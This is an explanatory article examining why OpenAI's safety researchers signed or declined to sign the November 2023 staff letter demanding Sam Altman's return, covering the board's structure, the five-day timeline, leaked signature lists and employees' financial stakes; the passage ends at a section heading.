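# Why OpenAI's safety researchers signed, or declined to sign, the November 2023 staff letter backing Sam Altman

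## The five days in November 2023 and the people involved

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the end of Monday, nearly all of its roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back. On Tuesday night, the board reached a deal for his return. Many of the signatories were safety researchers, employed to keep OpenAI's own technology from doing serious harm. Judging by leaked lists of names, other safety researchers had still not signed when most of their colleagues had. Both choices need explaining because the letter attacked directors whose role was to put safety and the public good ahead of profit.

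### How a nonprofit came to control a company

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* (2023), the founders had also considered a government project and an ordinary start-up. They saw no way to get a government project funded, and they did not want one for-profit company to hold such a technology. They set out to raise $1 billion, but training large models turned out to cost more.

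So in 2019 they set up a second entity, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money and pay its staff partly in equity. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the new company. Every investor and employee signed an agreement, with the terms in a large purple box at the front, that the OpenAI Charter, the organisation's statement of principles, came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Sutskever, who wrote the announcement with Brockman, was one of the directors who removed Brockman as chairman less than five years later.

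OpenAI's directors did not answer to shareholders, who in most companies can vote directors out. During the crisis, Fortune (2023) quoted the Charter's line that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and the company's operating agreement had the same effect in contract. Under the wording reproduced by the advocacy group Not For Private Gain, the duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. The law firm Foley & Lardner noted that the directors still owed the ordinary fiduciary duties of people who run a nonprofit, and that the Charter's grand language may have made those duties harder to apply. Even so, the board had the authority to make a decision that cost investors dearly, and Microsoft, which had pledged as much as $13 billion, could not overrule it.

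The board's practical position was weaker than its legal one. The Harvard Law Review's *Developments in the Law* observes that AI start-ups depend unusually heavily on scarce talent and on the resources of big technology companies. No contract obliged OpenAI's researchers to stay. Most of them had also joined after the investors did; the company had about 100 employees in March 2019.

By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman (the president and chairman) and Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked for the company. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. None of the independents held equity in OpenAI. Toner and McCauley had worked in effective altruism, a movement that tries to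 do the most good with a given sum of money and was an early funder of research on the long-term dangers of AI. Removing Altman required four votes, which came from the three independents and Sutskever.

The employees did have a financial stake. They held profit participation units (PPUs), which gave them a claim on OpenAI's future profits and were not ordinary shares. A PPU could therefore be worth a fortune or nothing, depending on whether the company prospered and on what a buyer would pay. (PPUs belong to the old structure. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every equity holder has owned ordinary stock.)

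A tender offer was pending at OpenAI when the board fired Altman. In a tender offer, investors buy employees' equity at a set price. Employees of private companies have few other chances to sell their equity.

### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday 17 November, the board announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples. OpenAI (2023) named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, and said that Brockman would stop chairing the board but keep his job. Brockman quit the same day. Fuller reasons emerged slowly, some only in May 2026, when Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. RTÉ reported that Sutskever told the court he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying".

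**Saturday 18 November.** Staff heard conflicting explanations for Altman's removal, two days before safety researchers had to decide whether to sign the letter. Sutskever, a board member, had told an all-hands meeting that the removal was needed to make sure OpenAI built AGI for everyone's benefit, and some employees took him to mean that Altman was pushing the technology too fast. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then wrote to staff that the cause was a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, not malfeasance or anything to do with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. On Sunday, Shear, the second interim chief, also denied that any specific disagreement on safety lay behind the firing.

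McCauley testified in 2026 that the board had received reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Her account is second-hand, and she had voted against Altman as a director. Texts shown to the jury at the same trial are firmer evidence that Altman kept in touch with Murati. During the days of his removal, he asked her whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad" (Click2Houston, 2026).

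**Sunday 19 November.** Altman went back to OpenAI's headquarters for talks on his return, but the talks failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Murati had used her two days as interim chief to press for the reinstatement of Altman and Brockman, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Microsoft then committed to hiring Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them into a new research subsidiary, so employees who threatened to resign now had other jobs available.

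On Monday 20 November, employees demanded in the staff letter that the whole board resign and that Altman and Brockman return. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to people with direct knowledge cited in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed, though he was a director and the letter therefore called for his own resignation from the board. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported his signature that morning in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*. He wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

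The other three directors did not change their position. One person close to the negotiations told reporters that the board was prepared to find out whether employees would really quit. Investors looked into legal action, and rival companies tried to recruit the researchers. Marc Benioff of Salesforce publicly offered to match the pay of any who joined his company. Late that night Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, wrote to staff that talks would resume in the morning "when everyone's had a little more sleep".

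On the night of Tuesday 21 November, the company announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new initial board. 404 Media reproduced the announcement in *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'*. The board would consist of Bret Taylor (formerly co-chief executive of Salesforce), Larry Summers (a former US Treasury secretary) and D'Angelo, who kept his seat while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, credited the outcome to the threat of a mass departure and to the Microsoft guarantee that made the threat believable.

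A week later, on 29 November, OpenAI published messages from Altman and Taylor confirming the new board. They also announced Murati's return to her old post and a non-voting observer's seat for Microsoft, and promised an independent review of what had happened. The change of directors itself mattered to the safety staff. Fortune (2024) described the three who left as the board members focused on AGI safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified in 2026 that she had worried that their replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

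### The safety staff

OpenAI split its safety work among several teams. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (December 2023) listed three: one for the risks of current models, one called Preparedness and one called Superalignment. A smaller number of policy and governance researchers worked alongside them.

The Superalignment team was the best known of OpenAI's safety teams. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend, and the team's task was to work out how to do this for systems much smarter than any person. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI set a four-year deadline and promised the effort 20% of the computing power the company had secured up to then, but gave no head count. Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, who had previously run alignment research at OpenAI. In November, Sutskever helped to fire Altman and then,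 within three days, signed the letter to bring him back.

Some members had come from Leike's earlier alignment team and others from elsewhere in the company. Leike told Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview published four months before the crisis, that he particularly wanted machine-learning researchers and engineers who had done little work on alignment before. So not everyone on the team was a veteran of the movement that had worried about AI for years. Leike also said that his team was poorly placed to audit OpenAI's systems because it was not independent of the company. He wanted outsiders to do that, since people easily convince themselves of what they have an incentive to believe.

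Applied safety covered work on models already in use. Leike's old alignment team had spent half its effort there, making GPT-4 follow instructions and behave acceptably, but the work spread through the company after ChatGPT became a hit. He estimated that more than a hundred people, and possibly hundreds, were involved. His is the only estimate from 2023 of the size of any of these groups, and it is a poor measure of the safety staff because much of the effort went into making a better product. Lilian Weng headed the team responsible for the safety of deployed systems, which handled problems such as misuse and harmful output.

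Miles Brundage led policy research. The governance researchers studied, among other things, how to test whether a model had dangerous capabilities, work that Leike described as close to his own team's. They included Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became one of OpenAI's best-known critics. By 2024 Brundage's group had an AGI Readiness team, which included Campbell. She said the team worried particularly about concentration of power, with a few companies controlling most of the world's AI capability.

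OpenAI had announced its Preparedness team only weeks before the crisis, in October 2023, under Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT. The team was still hiring, partly through a public contest with prizes of $25,000 in credits. *Frontier risk and preparedness* says the team would measure whether new models could help with cyberattacks, biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or individually tailored persuasion, and whether they could copy themselves and survive without human help. The team would also write OpenAI's policy for responding if they could.

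All these leaders kept their standing through the five days, at least formally. In his 29 November message, Altman thanked a leadership team that he said could run the company without him, and he listed its members by first name, including Lilian, Miles and Jan. Sutskever was not on the list. Altman wrote separately that he had no ill will toward Sutskever and that they were discussing how Sutskever might continue working at OpenAI.

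### The resignations of the first night

Late on Friday, two days before Microsoft's offer, Madry reportedly resigned along with Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, and Szymon Sidor, a researcher who had been at OpenAI for seven years. The Information broke the news in *Three Senior OpenAI Researchers Resign as Crisis Deepens*, citing unnamed people who said the three had told associates of their decision. Other outlets, including SiliconANGLE in *AI coup* (2023), repeated the report within hours without confirming it independently.

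In his message of 29 November, Altman wrote that he was happy that "Jakub, Szymon, and Aleksander" had rejoined, which confirms the report that they had left. His claim in the same message that OpenAI "didn't lose a single employee" is true only because they came back. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (Mądry, 2023), which he submitted to a US Senate forum, shows that by 6 December he was again speaking for the company as head of Preparedness.

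Their motive is less certain. The Information quoted none of the three on why they left. Its reporters attributed the departures both to disappointment at Altman's removal and to an old dispute inside the company over safety practices. Support for Altman is the natural reading, since the men left hours after he did and returned when he did, but they could also have been protesting how the board had acted, or have judged that the company was about to collapse. Only Madry ran a safety team. Neither the staff letter nor the promise of a job at Microsoft could have motivated him, because neither existed on Friday night.

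## What the letter said and which safety researchers signed it

The letter consisted of five short paragraphs, in which OpenAI employees addressed the directors as "you", and a growing list of names. Employees finished it in a hurry. In it they complained that the board had replaced Murati as interim chief and cited Microsoft's new subsidiary, both of which date from Sunday night, and VentureBeat reported that news of the letter broke before six on Monday morning, with about 500 names already on it. Roughly two-thirds of the company had therefore signed within hours, so a safety researcher who went to bed on Sunday night would have woken to a letter that most colleagues had already signed.

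### The text and its demands

In the letter's opening paragraph, the employees wrote that they had developed the best models, that millions of people used their products, and that their work on AI safety and governance "shapes global norms". They did not mention safety again. They used the word "mission" four times, mostly to accuse the directors of damaging it.

The employees wrote that the way the board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman had put all of OpenAI's work at risk. They said the leadership team had asked many times for specific facts, but the directors had never supplied written evidence. They also accused the directors of negotiating in bad faith and of replacing Murati within two days, against the company's interests. They concluded that the board lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI.

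The employees did not defend Altman's conduct in the letter. They named him three times: as the man the board had dismissed, as joint head of the Microsoft subsidiary, and as someone to reinstate. The board had publicly accused him of not being consistently candid. The employees replied that they had seen no written evidence, which is weaker than saying the accusation was false. Sherwood News, in *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* (2024), described the document as an open letter in support of Altman, which is a fair account of its effect. But a researcher who suspected that Altman had misled the directors could still have agreed with every charge in the letter, as long as the researcher also thought the directors had handled the matter badly.

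The accusation that bore most directly on the safety staff concerned OpenAI's mission. The employees alleged that the directors had told the company's executives that its destruction "would be consistent with the mission". They did not say which director made the remark or what prompted it, so the letter gives only one side's account of a private negotiation. The idea has a basis in OpenAI's founding documents, which put the duty to humanity ahead of profit. A product engineer probably took the remark as indifference to years of work, but a safety researcher who had joined because of that duty might have thought it either reckless or correct.

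The employees first wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft's subsidiary, and two sentences later that "we will take this step imminently" unless the board met their demands. The first wording did not commit anyone to leaving, the letter set no date, and signing it was not a notice of resignation. A safety researcher with doubts about working for Microsoft could therefore point to the milder wording and sign without having decided to leave.

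The employees demanded that all the current directors resign, and that the board appoint two new lead independent directors and reinstate Altman and Brockman. They suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd as the new directors. Hurd, a former Republican congressman, had sat on OpenAI's board until earlier that year. Since the nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, the directors whom the employees had just called incompetent would have had to make these appointments before they left.

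The letter demanded that "all current board members" resign. That included Sutskever, who signed it. The Irish Times reported that the demand was aimed at the three directors still holding out, and that Sutskever had not said he would give up his own seat. His case shows that signing did not necessarily mean agreeing with the whole letter. The signatories wrote that "we all unexpectedly learned of your decision", but Sutskever had voted for it. They also complained that the board had produced no written evidence, though Sutskever later testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for it. In a public message that day, quoted by Fortune (2023), he promised to do everything he could "to reunite the company". He seems to have signed mainly to end the crisis.

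The employees got only part of what they had demanded. Taylor joined the new board, but Hurd did not, and D'Angelo kept his seat (Fortune, 2024). Under the letter's terms, even one remaining director was enough to trigger the resignations, but no mass departure followed. Most signatories apparently cared more about Altman's return than about replacing every director.

### How many people signed

Three versions of the list leaked, with about 505, 667 and 702 names. The journalist Kara Swisher posted a copy early on Monday, when the letter had 505 signatures, and said the company had 700 employees. VentureBeat put the number of employees at 700 in one place and 770 in another, and later reports used about 770. The 505 signatures represented 72% of employees on the smaller figure and 66% on the larger. By Monday afternoon the letter had 700 signatures, according to a reporter whom VentureBeat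 cited. The Sun Journal reported more than 700, citing a person familiar with the matter.

The last leaked version had 702 names, and Sherwood News found nothing more recent when it looked ten months later. Higher figures were published only as totals, without a list of names. Good Morning America reported at least 725 on Tuesday, and The Irish Times gave the highest figure, 747, for the end of Monday. A total of 737, of unclear origin, also circulated.

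| Signatures | Where the figure comes from | Remaining employees, out of 770 | Are the names public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 505 | List leaked early on Monday | 265 | Yes |
| 667 | Second leaked list | 103 | Yes |
| 702 | Last leaked list | 68 | Yes |
| At least 725 | Good Morning America | At most 45 | No |
| 737 | Reported total of unclear origin | 33 | No |
| 747 | The Irish Times | 23 | No |

More than 95% of employees signed whether the count was 737 or 747, but the higher count reduces the number who did not sign from 33 to 23. The headcount of 770 may also be rounded. If the true figure was ten higher or lower, 747 signatures would leave anywhere from 13 to 33 people who did not sign.

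The later totals also make a name's absence from the last leaked list weaker evidence that the person never signed. Of the 68 people missing from that list, 35 later signed if the final count was 737, or 45 if it was 747. So a missing employee about whom nothing else is known probably did sign in the end. The safety researchers later writers have focused on may not have been typical of the 68, but the lists alone cannot show whether they were.

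### Safety researchers on the list

The 667-name version begins with 24 names, mostly of senior people, that are not in alphabetical order. Murati and Lightcap come first. The rest are alphabetical by first name, with a few errors. VentureBeat described the letter as signed by twelve high-ranking employees, including Sutskever, whose name is twelfth on the list. The first twelve were therefore probably the signatories presented to the public from the start.

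After the opening group, the letter lists signatories alphabetically by first name, so a name's position doesn't show when that person signed. For example, Steven Adler, who worked on tests for dangerous capabilities, is number 593.

Comparing the three leaked versions gives only a rough order of signing. The online document people were signing reportedly crashed, and after that the organisers could add names only slowly, so someone who asked to sign early on Monday might have appeared on the list hours later. Lilian Weng's first name has an extra "l" on the list, which suggests someone else may have typed it for her. A couple of pairs of entries look like the same person under a long and a short form of one name, so even 667 may be slightly too high.

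At least eleven well-known people who worked on safety or close to it are on the 667-name list:

- **In the opening group:** Weng, Sutskever, Miles Brundage, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Kokotajlo later counted among the staff working on long-term safety.
- **In the alphabetical part:** Adler; Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher; Gretchen Krueger, of the policy research group; Richard Ngo, who worked on governance; Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Superalignment; Ryan Lowe, an alignment researcher; and Todor Markov, who worked on safety.

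Nine others are missing from it, and were still missing when the 702-name version leaked:

- **Superalignment:** Jan Leike, Collin Burns, Leo Gao, Jeff Wu, William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner.
- **Policy and governance:** Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Girish Sastry.

Searching the list by surname alone can mislead. It includes one Burns and five people named Wu, but neither Collin Burns nor Jeff Wu.

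Leike is the only head of a safety team who was still at the company on Monday and whose name is missing from the 667-name list. Sutskever, Weng and Brundage all signed near the top. Madry, the head of Preparedness, is also missing, as are Pachocki and Sidor, but all three had quit on Friday and so could not threaten to resign.

Below that level, a person's team does not predict very well whether they signed, and even people who shared a manager and a research agenda made different choices. Brundage and Krueger signed, while O'Keefe and Sastry, who also worked on policy, had not by the last leak. Ngo and Kokotajlo both worked on governance, but only Ngo is on the list. Izmailov signed, while several of his closest collaborators did not.

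A missing name does not amount to support for the board. Leike had not signed by the last leak, but he had publicly called on the directors to resign, which was the letter's main demand. Aschenbrenner, who later spoke of pressure to sign, is a clearer case of someone declining to sign. Others may have been asleep, on leave or waiting to learn more, or may have wanted Altman back but objected to the threat to join Microsoft. Rosie Campbell, the policy researcher who later testified about her worries over the new directors, is not on the 667-name list either, but most of the more than 100 employees missing from it signed soon afterwards.

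Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder who did not work on a safety team, was also missing from the last leaked list. The 68 absent employees included people in recruiting, marketing and accounting, and safety researchers were a minority of them. Outside readers began to make a narrower claim that week, that alignment researchers were disproportionately absent.

### The authors of two alignment papers

Readers of the first leaked list noticed that it included hardly any of the researchers who wrote *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023), a well-known OpenAI paper that used GPT-4 to describe what made individual neurons in a smaller model activate. Most of these researchers worked on alignment, which makes them a convenient sample of the people most concerned with controlling future systems.

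The paper has ten authors, but Nick Cammarata had left OpenAI about eight weeks before the crisis and could not have signed. Sutskever, Gabriel Goh and Henk Tillman are on the 667-name list. Steven Bills and Dan Mossing had also signed by the time the 702-name version leaked, but Leike, Wu, Saunders and Gao had not. Five of the nine eligible authors had therefore signed (56%), compared with 702 of 770 employees across the company (91%).

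A short calculation shows how surprising that is. Suppose that each of the nine decided independently and signed with the same probability as any other employee, p = 702/770 ≈ 0.912. The expected number of signatures is then 8.2. The probability that exactly k of the nine sign is

C(9, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways of choosing k people out of nine. For k = 5 there are 126 ways, and the formula gives about 0.48%. Adding the much smaller probabilities for four signatures or fewer brings the total to about 0.53%. If the nine had been ordinary employees deciding separately, so low a turnout would have occurred about once in 190 times.

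This would be strong evidence that something set the group apart if its members had decided independently, but they almost certainly did not. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Saunders and Wu led and managed the project, and Leike and Wu managed people who worked on it. These three and Gao were the only authors missing from the last leaked list. The four may have talked to one another that night, and a junior researcher might reasonably have waited to see what his managers did. In the extreme case, where the four in effect made one decision together, they count as a single absence, which had a probability of about 9%.

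Readers also picked this paper because its authors were missing from the letter. OpenAI's employees had written many papers, and anyone who checks enough author lists will eventually find a lopsided one. If fifty separate groups of nine all signed at the company's rate, the chance that at least one would have so few signatures is about 23%. Nobody is known to have checked fifty papers, and this one was an obvious place to look for alignment researchers, but 0.53% is still too low because people noticed the pattern before they tested it.

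The exact number would also change with other reasonable choices of author list and signature list. Leike, Wu and colleagues presented the same research on OpenAI's website, under the same title, with only seven authors, leaving out Sutskever and Goh, who both signed. Three of those seven had signed by the last leak, which gives about 0.17% by the same calculation. Using all nine authors and the 667-name list, on which only three of them appear, gives about 0.03%. Later signatures could push the result the other way. If three of the four missing authors were among the 35 to 45 employees who signed after the last leak, eight of the nine would have signed, close to the rate for the whole company.

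*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), published in December, weeks after the crisis, describes training a strong model on a weaker model's imperfect answers, as a stand-in for humans trying to supervise AI more capable than themselves. Five of its twelve authors are on the 667-name list. This is only a partial second check, because four of the twelve (Sutskever, Leike, Wu and Gao) had also worked on the neuron paper, and counting them twice would exaggerate the evidence.

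That leaves eight new people. Four of them, Izmailov, Bowen Baker, Yining Chen and Adrien Ecoffet, are on the list of 667 signatures. Burns, Aschenbrenner, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Manas Joglekar are not, although Kirchner had signed by the time the 702-name version leaked. With 87% of the company signed at that stage, eight employees chosen at random would include four or fewer signers about 1.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the first result, and some of these people also worked under Leike, but the lower signing rate does appear again among researchers nobody had singled out when the pattern was first noticed.

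A rough headcount, which doesn't rely on any one paper, also suggests that safety researchers were less likely to sign than other staff. Kokotajlo later told Fortune, in an interview cited by Sherwood News, that about 30 OpenAI staff had been working on long-term safety. The nine non-signers all did work of that kind. Jonathan Uesato and Yuri Burda, whom Sherwood News listed among the members of the group who later left, were also missing from the last leaked list. If all eleven belonged to Kokotajlo's 30, more than a third of the group had not signed by then, about four times the rate for the company. His figure is an estimate from memory, and the boundaries of the group are vague. As many as 19 of the 30 could also have signed, so signers may well have been the majority even among the people most worried about advanced AI.

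## The case that money decided it

When the board fired Altman, OpenAI's employees were weeks away from a chance to sell their profit participation units at about three times the price of the previous spring. By the time the letter appeared on Monday, the sale seemed to depend on his return, and signing was the easiest way for an ordinary employee to help bring him back. If money decided the matter, alignment researchers, like salespeople, could have signed simply because they wanted the sale to go through, whatever they thought of Altman or the directors.

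### The sale that the firing put at risk

A month before the crisis, Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI was negotiating to sell employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion. (Press reports usually say "shares", though employees held PPUs.) Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm founded by Joshua Kushner, led the buyers. According to Fortune (2023), Thrive had invested nearly $130 million in OpenAI earlier that year at a valuation of $29 billion. CNBC, in a report republished by Newsio (2023), put the earlier valuation at about $28 billion and dated it to April. The investors would buy existing units, so their money would go to employees and other holders, not to OpenAI.

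The sale was in its final stages when Altman was fired, and The Information reported that it had been expected to close as soon as December. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell thought the deal would collapse or go ahead at a lower price. By Saturday night, the sale looked safe again because staff were trying to bring Altman and Brockman back. So before the letter existed, people who held OpenAI equity had a weekend to notice that the sale was more likely to go ahead if Altman returned.

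On Monday, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman* explicitly linked the employees' payout to Altman's return. Thrive was pressing ahead on the assumption that it could get him back, but it had not yet wired the money, and the plan was in jeopardy if he stayed away. Another investor, Vinod Khosla, predicted a legal battle of several months if D'Angelo did not give way, which would have lasted well beyond the planned closing date. The report about Thrive's intentions rested on one unnamed person. Thrive was working for Altman's return, so it stood to gain if employees believed that their payout depended on him.

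OpenAI's managers had the investors in mind from the start. Lightcap, the chief operating officer, made his first call on Friday to Kushner.

After Tuesday's deal, The Information reported that the share sale was back on track and that the investors would buy up to $1 billion of equity, and possibly more, from employees and other holders. CNBC's source said the deadline had moved to 5 January. By mid-February the sale was complete at the original $86 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024), which attributed the delay to Altman's removal. The employees who sold got the price they had hoped for in October.

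### What safety researchers had to sell

If OpenAI's 770 employees had been the only sellers and had sold $1 billion of equity in equal amounts, each would have received about $1.3 million. The real amounts must have varied a great deal, because how much someone could sell depended on how long they had worked there, how much of their equity had vested and any cap the buyers placed on individual sellers. Any figure for the safety teams would therefore be a guess.

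Typical pay gives a better idea of the size of an individual stake. Base salaries started at about $300,000, with around $2 million in equity spread over four years, according to Sohail's summary of Business Insider reporting, *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*. An equity package of that size granted at the $29 billion valuation would have been worth about $5.9 million at $86 billion, assuming no dilution from new equity.

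Recent recruits had much less to sell. Someone hired in July 2023, when OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, would have earned about a tenth of a four-year package by mid-November, even if it vested evenly from the first day. The December sale would have meant little to that person, though the company's long-term value would still have mattered. Researchers who came from Leike's earlier alignment team probably had more to gain from the sale.

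Sutskever testified in May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI's for-profit arm was worth about $7 billion, according to The American Bazaar. That is a founder's stake at 2026 prices, so it is almost no guide to what an ordinary researcher owned in 2023. But money alone doesn't explain his conduct. He was probably among the employees with the most to lose, yet he voted to remove Altman on Friday, when the sale was a few weeks away. A desire to protect his equity could explain why he signed the letter on Monday, but not that vote.

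In court he gave a different reason for reversing himself. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported that he feared the instability after the firing would destroy OpenAI, and that he called his reversal "a Hail Mary", meaning a last desperate attempt. He had billions of dollars in the company, so he was unlikely to volunteer a financial motive. But a researcher who cared only about the work would also have feared OpenAI's destruction.

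### What employees told Business Insider

The most direct evidence that money mattered comes from current and former employees who spoke to Business Insider in the weeks after the crisis. Sohail and DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) both summarised their account. One employee said Altman was not the best chief executive, but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity" were at stake. A former employee still in touch with the staff called the threat to join Microsoft "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked".

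Several of them did not want to work at Microsoft. A current employee described it as "the biggest and slowest" of the major technology companies, and another said they had all left large corporations to move fast. Many were relieved they did not have to go.

The signers also had financial doubts about moving to Microsoft. Microsoft had agreed only verbally to hire everyone at the same level of pay, and one employee thought Microsoft was unlikely to compensate people for the OpenAI equity they would lose. If the staff left, the tender offer would be cancelled and that equity would be worth nothing. Carrying out the threat to leave would have destroyed what the signers were trying to protect, which is a good reason to call it a bluff.

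Employees may have been bluffing more about joining Microsoft than about resigning. According to DailyAI, insiders said that employees were ready to quit but meant to look for jobs at other AI start-ups. Some employees also told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign. An employee could have signed for the money and under pressure from colleagues, and still have been willing to quit.

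People seldom volunteer that they acted for money, so the remark about millions of dollars is good evidence of what that employee was thinking. It is weaker evidence about the more than 700 people who signed, and neither summary identifies any of the speakers as a safety researcher. The former employee who called the threat a bluff had probably left before the crisis, since Altman said on 29 November that OpenAI had not lost anyone. If so, that person never had to decide whether to sign and was describing what friends had said.

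### What Microsoft had promised

Microsoft's preparations had gone further than those employees knew. GeekWire examined more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit, including text messages between Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and were ready to file them when the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. Nadella confirmed the figure in a deposition.

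Nadella repeated the estimate at the 2026 trial, where he said it covered salaries, stock packages and the equity people expected to receive, according to The American Bazaar. Divided among 770 people, $25 billion comes to about $32 million each, or sixteen times the typical package in Sohail's summary. The stakes of a few senior people must account for some of the difference. Older grants had also grown in value, and the estimate may have included years of future pay. Even so, the figure suggests that much more money was at risk than the December sale alone.

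OpenAI's staff could not see this calculation in November 2023. When Nadella announced the Microsoft jobs on Sunday night, he also said that Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI and looked forward to working with Shear (*A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, 2023).

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made the public promise about pay in a post on Tuesday. The Hill's *Microsoft offering to match compensation for OpenAI employees threatening to resign* quoted him as promising "a role at Microsoft that matches your compensation". CNBC said in another report, republished by Newsio (2023), that it was unclear whether the offer came with conditions.

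If the highest reported count is right, 747 people had already signed by then, so Scott's post cannot have prompted most of the signatures. Employees may still have heard a similar promise privately on Sunday night or Monday.

Some employees might have been worse off even if Microsoft had kept its word. GeekWire described the $25 billion estimate as covering unvested equity. PPUs that had already vested would have remained a claim on the profits of a company that had just lost its staff, and those were presumably the units that employees had been about to sell. A long-serving researcher could have moved to Microsoft on the same pay and still lost most of the value of the equity they had earned over several years at OpenAI.

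Other employers offered to make up the loss too. Fortune (2023) reported that Benioff's offer from Salesforce covered cash and equity, but only for researchers who had already resigned. He separately extended it to OpenAI employees whose US visa status the upheaval might affect. Researchers with such offers had little reason to fear unemployment, but a new job might not have come close to the value of their PPUs.

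How well money explains the signatures also depends on how far employees trusted Microsoft. If they believed it would replace everything they stood to lose financially, quitting would cost them nothing and their threat was credible, but they had no financial reason to want Altman back at OpenAI. If they doubted it, they had a strong financial reason to want him back and an equally strong reason not to leave. The employees who spoke to Business Insider mostly doubted Microsoft, but they needed the directors to believe that they trusted it.

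The threat to leave also gave other employees a reason to leave, much as a run on a bank gives even contented customers a reason to withdraw their savings. The more people seemed ready to go, the less OpenAI would be worth to those who stayed. An employee who would happily have worked under Shear might still have concluded on Monday that the company would soon be gone.

### What one signature was worth

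All the employees with equity shared an interest in Altman's return, but it does not follow that each had much of a financial reason to sign. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose an employee owns units worth $2 million at the $86 billion valuation. At the old valuation of $29 billion they would be worth

$2 million × 29/86 ≈ $0.67 million,

ignoring dilution, the shrinking of each holder's share when a company issues new equity. Now suppose that one extra signature raises the chance of Altman's return by 0.1 percentage points. This number is invented too, but it is a reasonable average: if 750 signatures together raised the chance by 75 points, each contributed 0.1. The expected gain to the signer is

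0.001 × (value of the units if Altman returns − value if he does not).

The result depends on what would happen to the units without him.

| If Altman does not return | Value of the units | Loss to the employee | Value of one signature to its signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The units become worthless | $0 | $2 million | $2,000 |
| They fall back to the spring price | $0.67 million | $1.33 million | About $1,330 |
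| Microsoft replaces them in full | $2 million | $0 | $0 |

Even in the worst case, signing is worth $2,000 to the employee, less than two days' pay on a salary of $300,000. The employee has $2 million at stake but very little control over the outcome, and will collect the same amount if Altman returns without that signature. Economists call this a free-rider problem. It was worse for late signers. Once 700 colleagues had signed, one more name probably changed the odds by much less than 0.1 percentage points. At 0.01 points, a signature would be worth $200 at most.

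Signing took a few moments and committed nobody to leaving, so even a weak reason could have been enough. An employee with no firm opinion about Altman or the board might well have signed for an expected gain of $200, or from a vague sense that signing could only help. Money could therefore have led hundreds of employees to sign even if none of them was especially greedy.

Equity also gave employees a much stronger reason to recruit one another. If all 770 held the same units as the invented employee, one more signature would be worth up to $2,000 to each of them, or about $1.5 million to the staff as a whole. Someone who persuaded fifty colleagues to sign would have an expected gain of up to $100,000. This makes financial interest hard to separate from social pressure, especially if people sign once enough others have, as in a threshold model.

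The arithmetic also limits what one can infer from the letter about employees' values. The Harvard Law Review's chapter *Artificial Intelligence* takes the success of Microsoft and an "irreplaceable labor force" in restoring Altman as a sign that OpenAI may have drifted far from its original commitments. But if the typical signer gave up nothing by signing and protected a large sum, the signature is poor evidence that they would have put money ahead of the mission if the choice had been hard.

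### Non-signers held the same kind of equity

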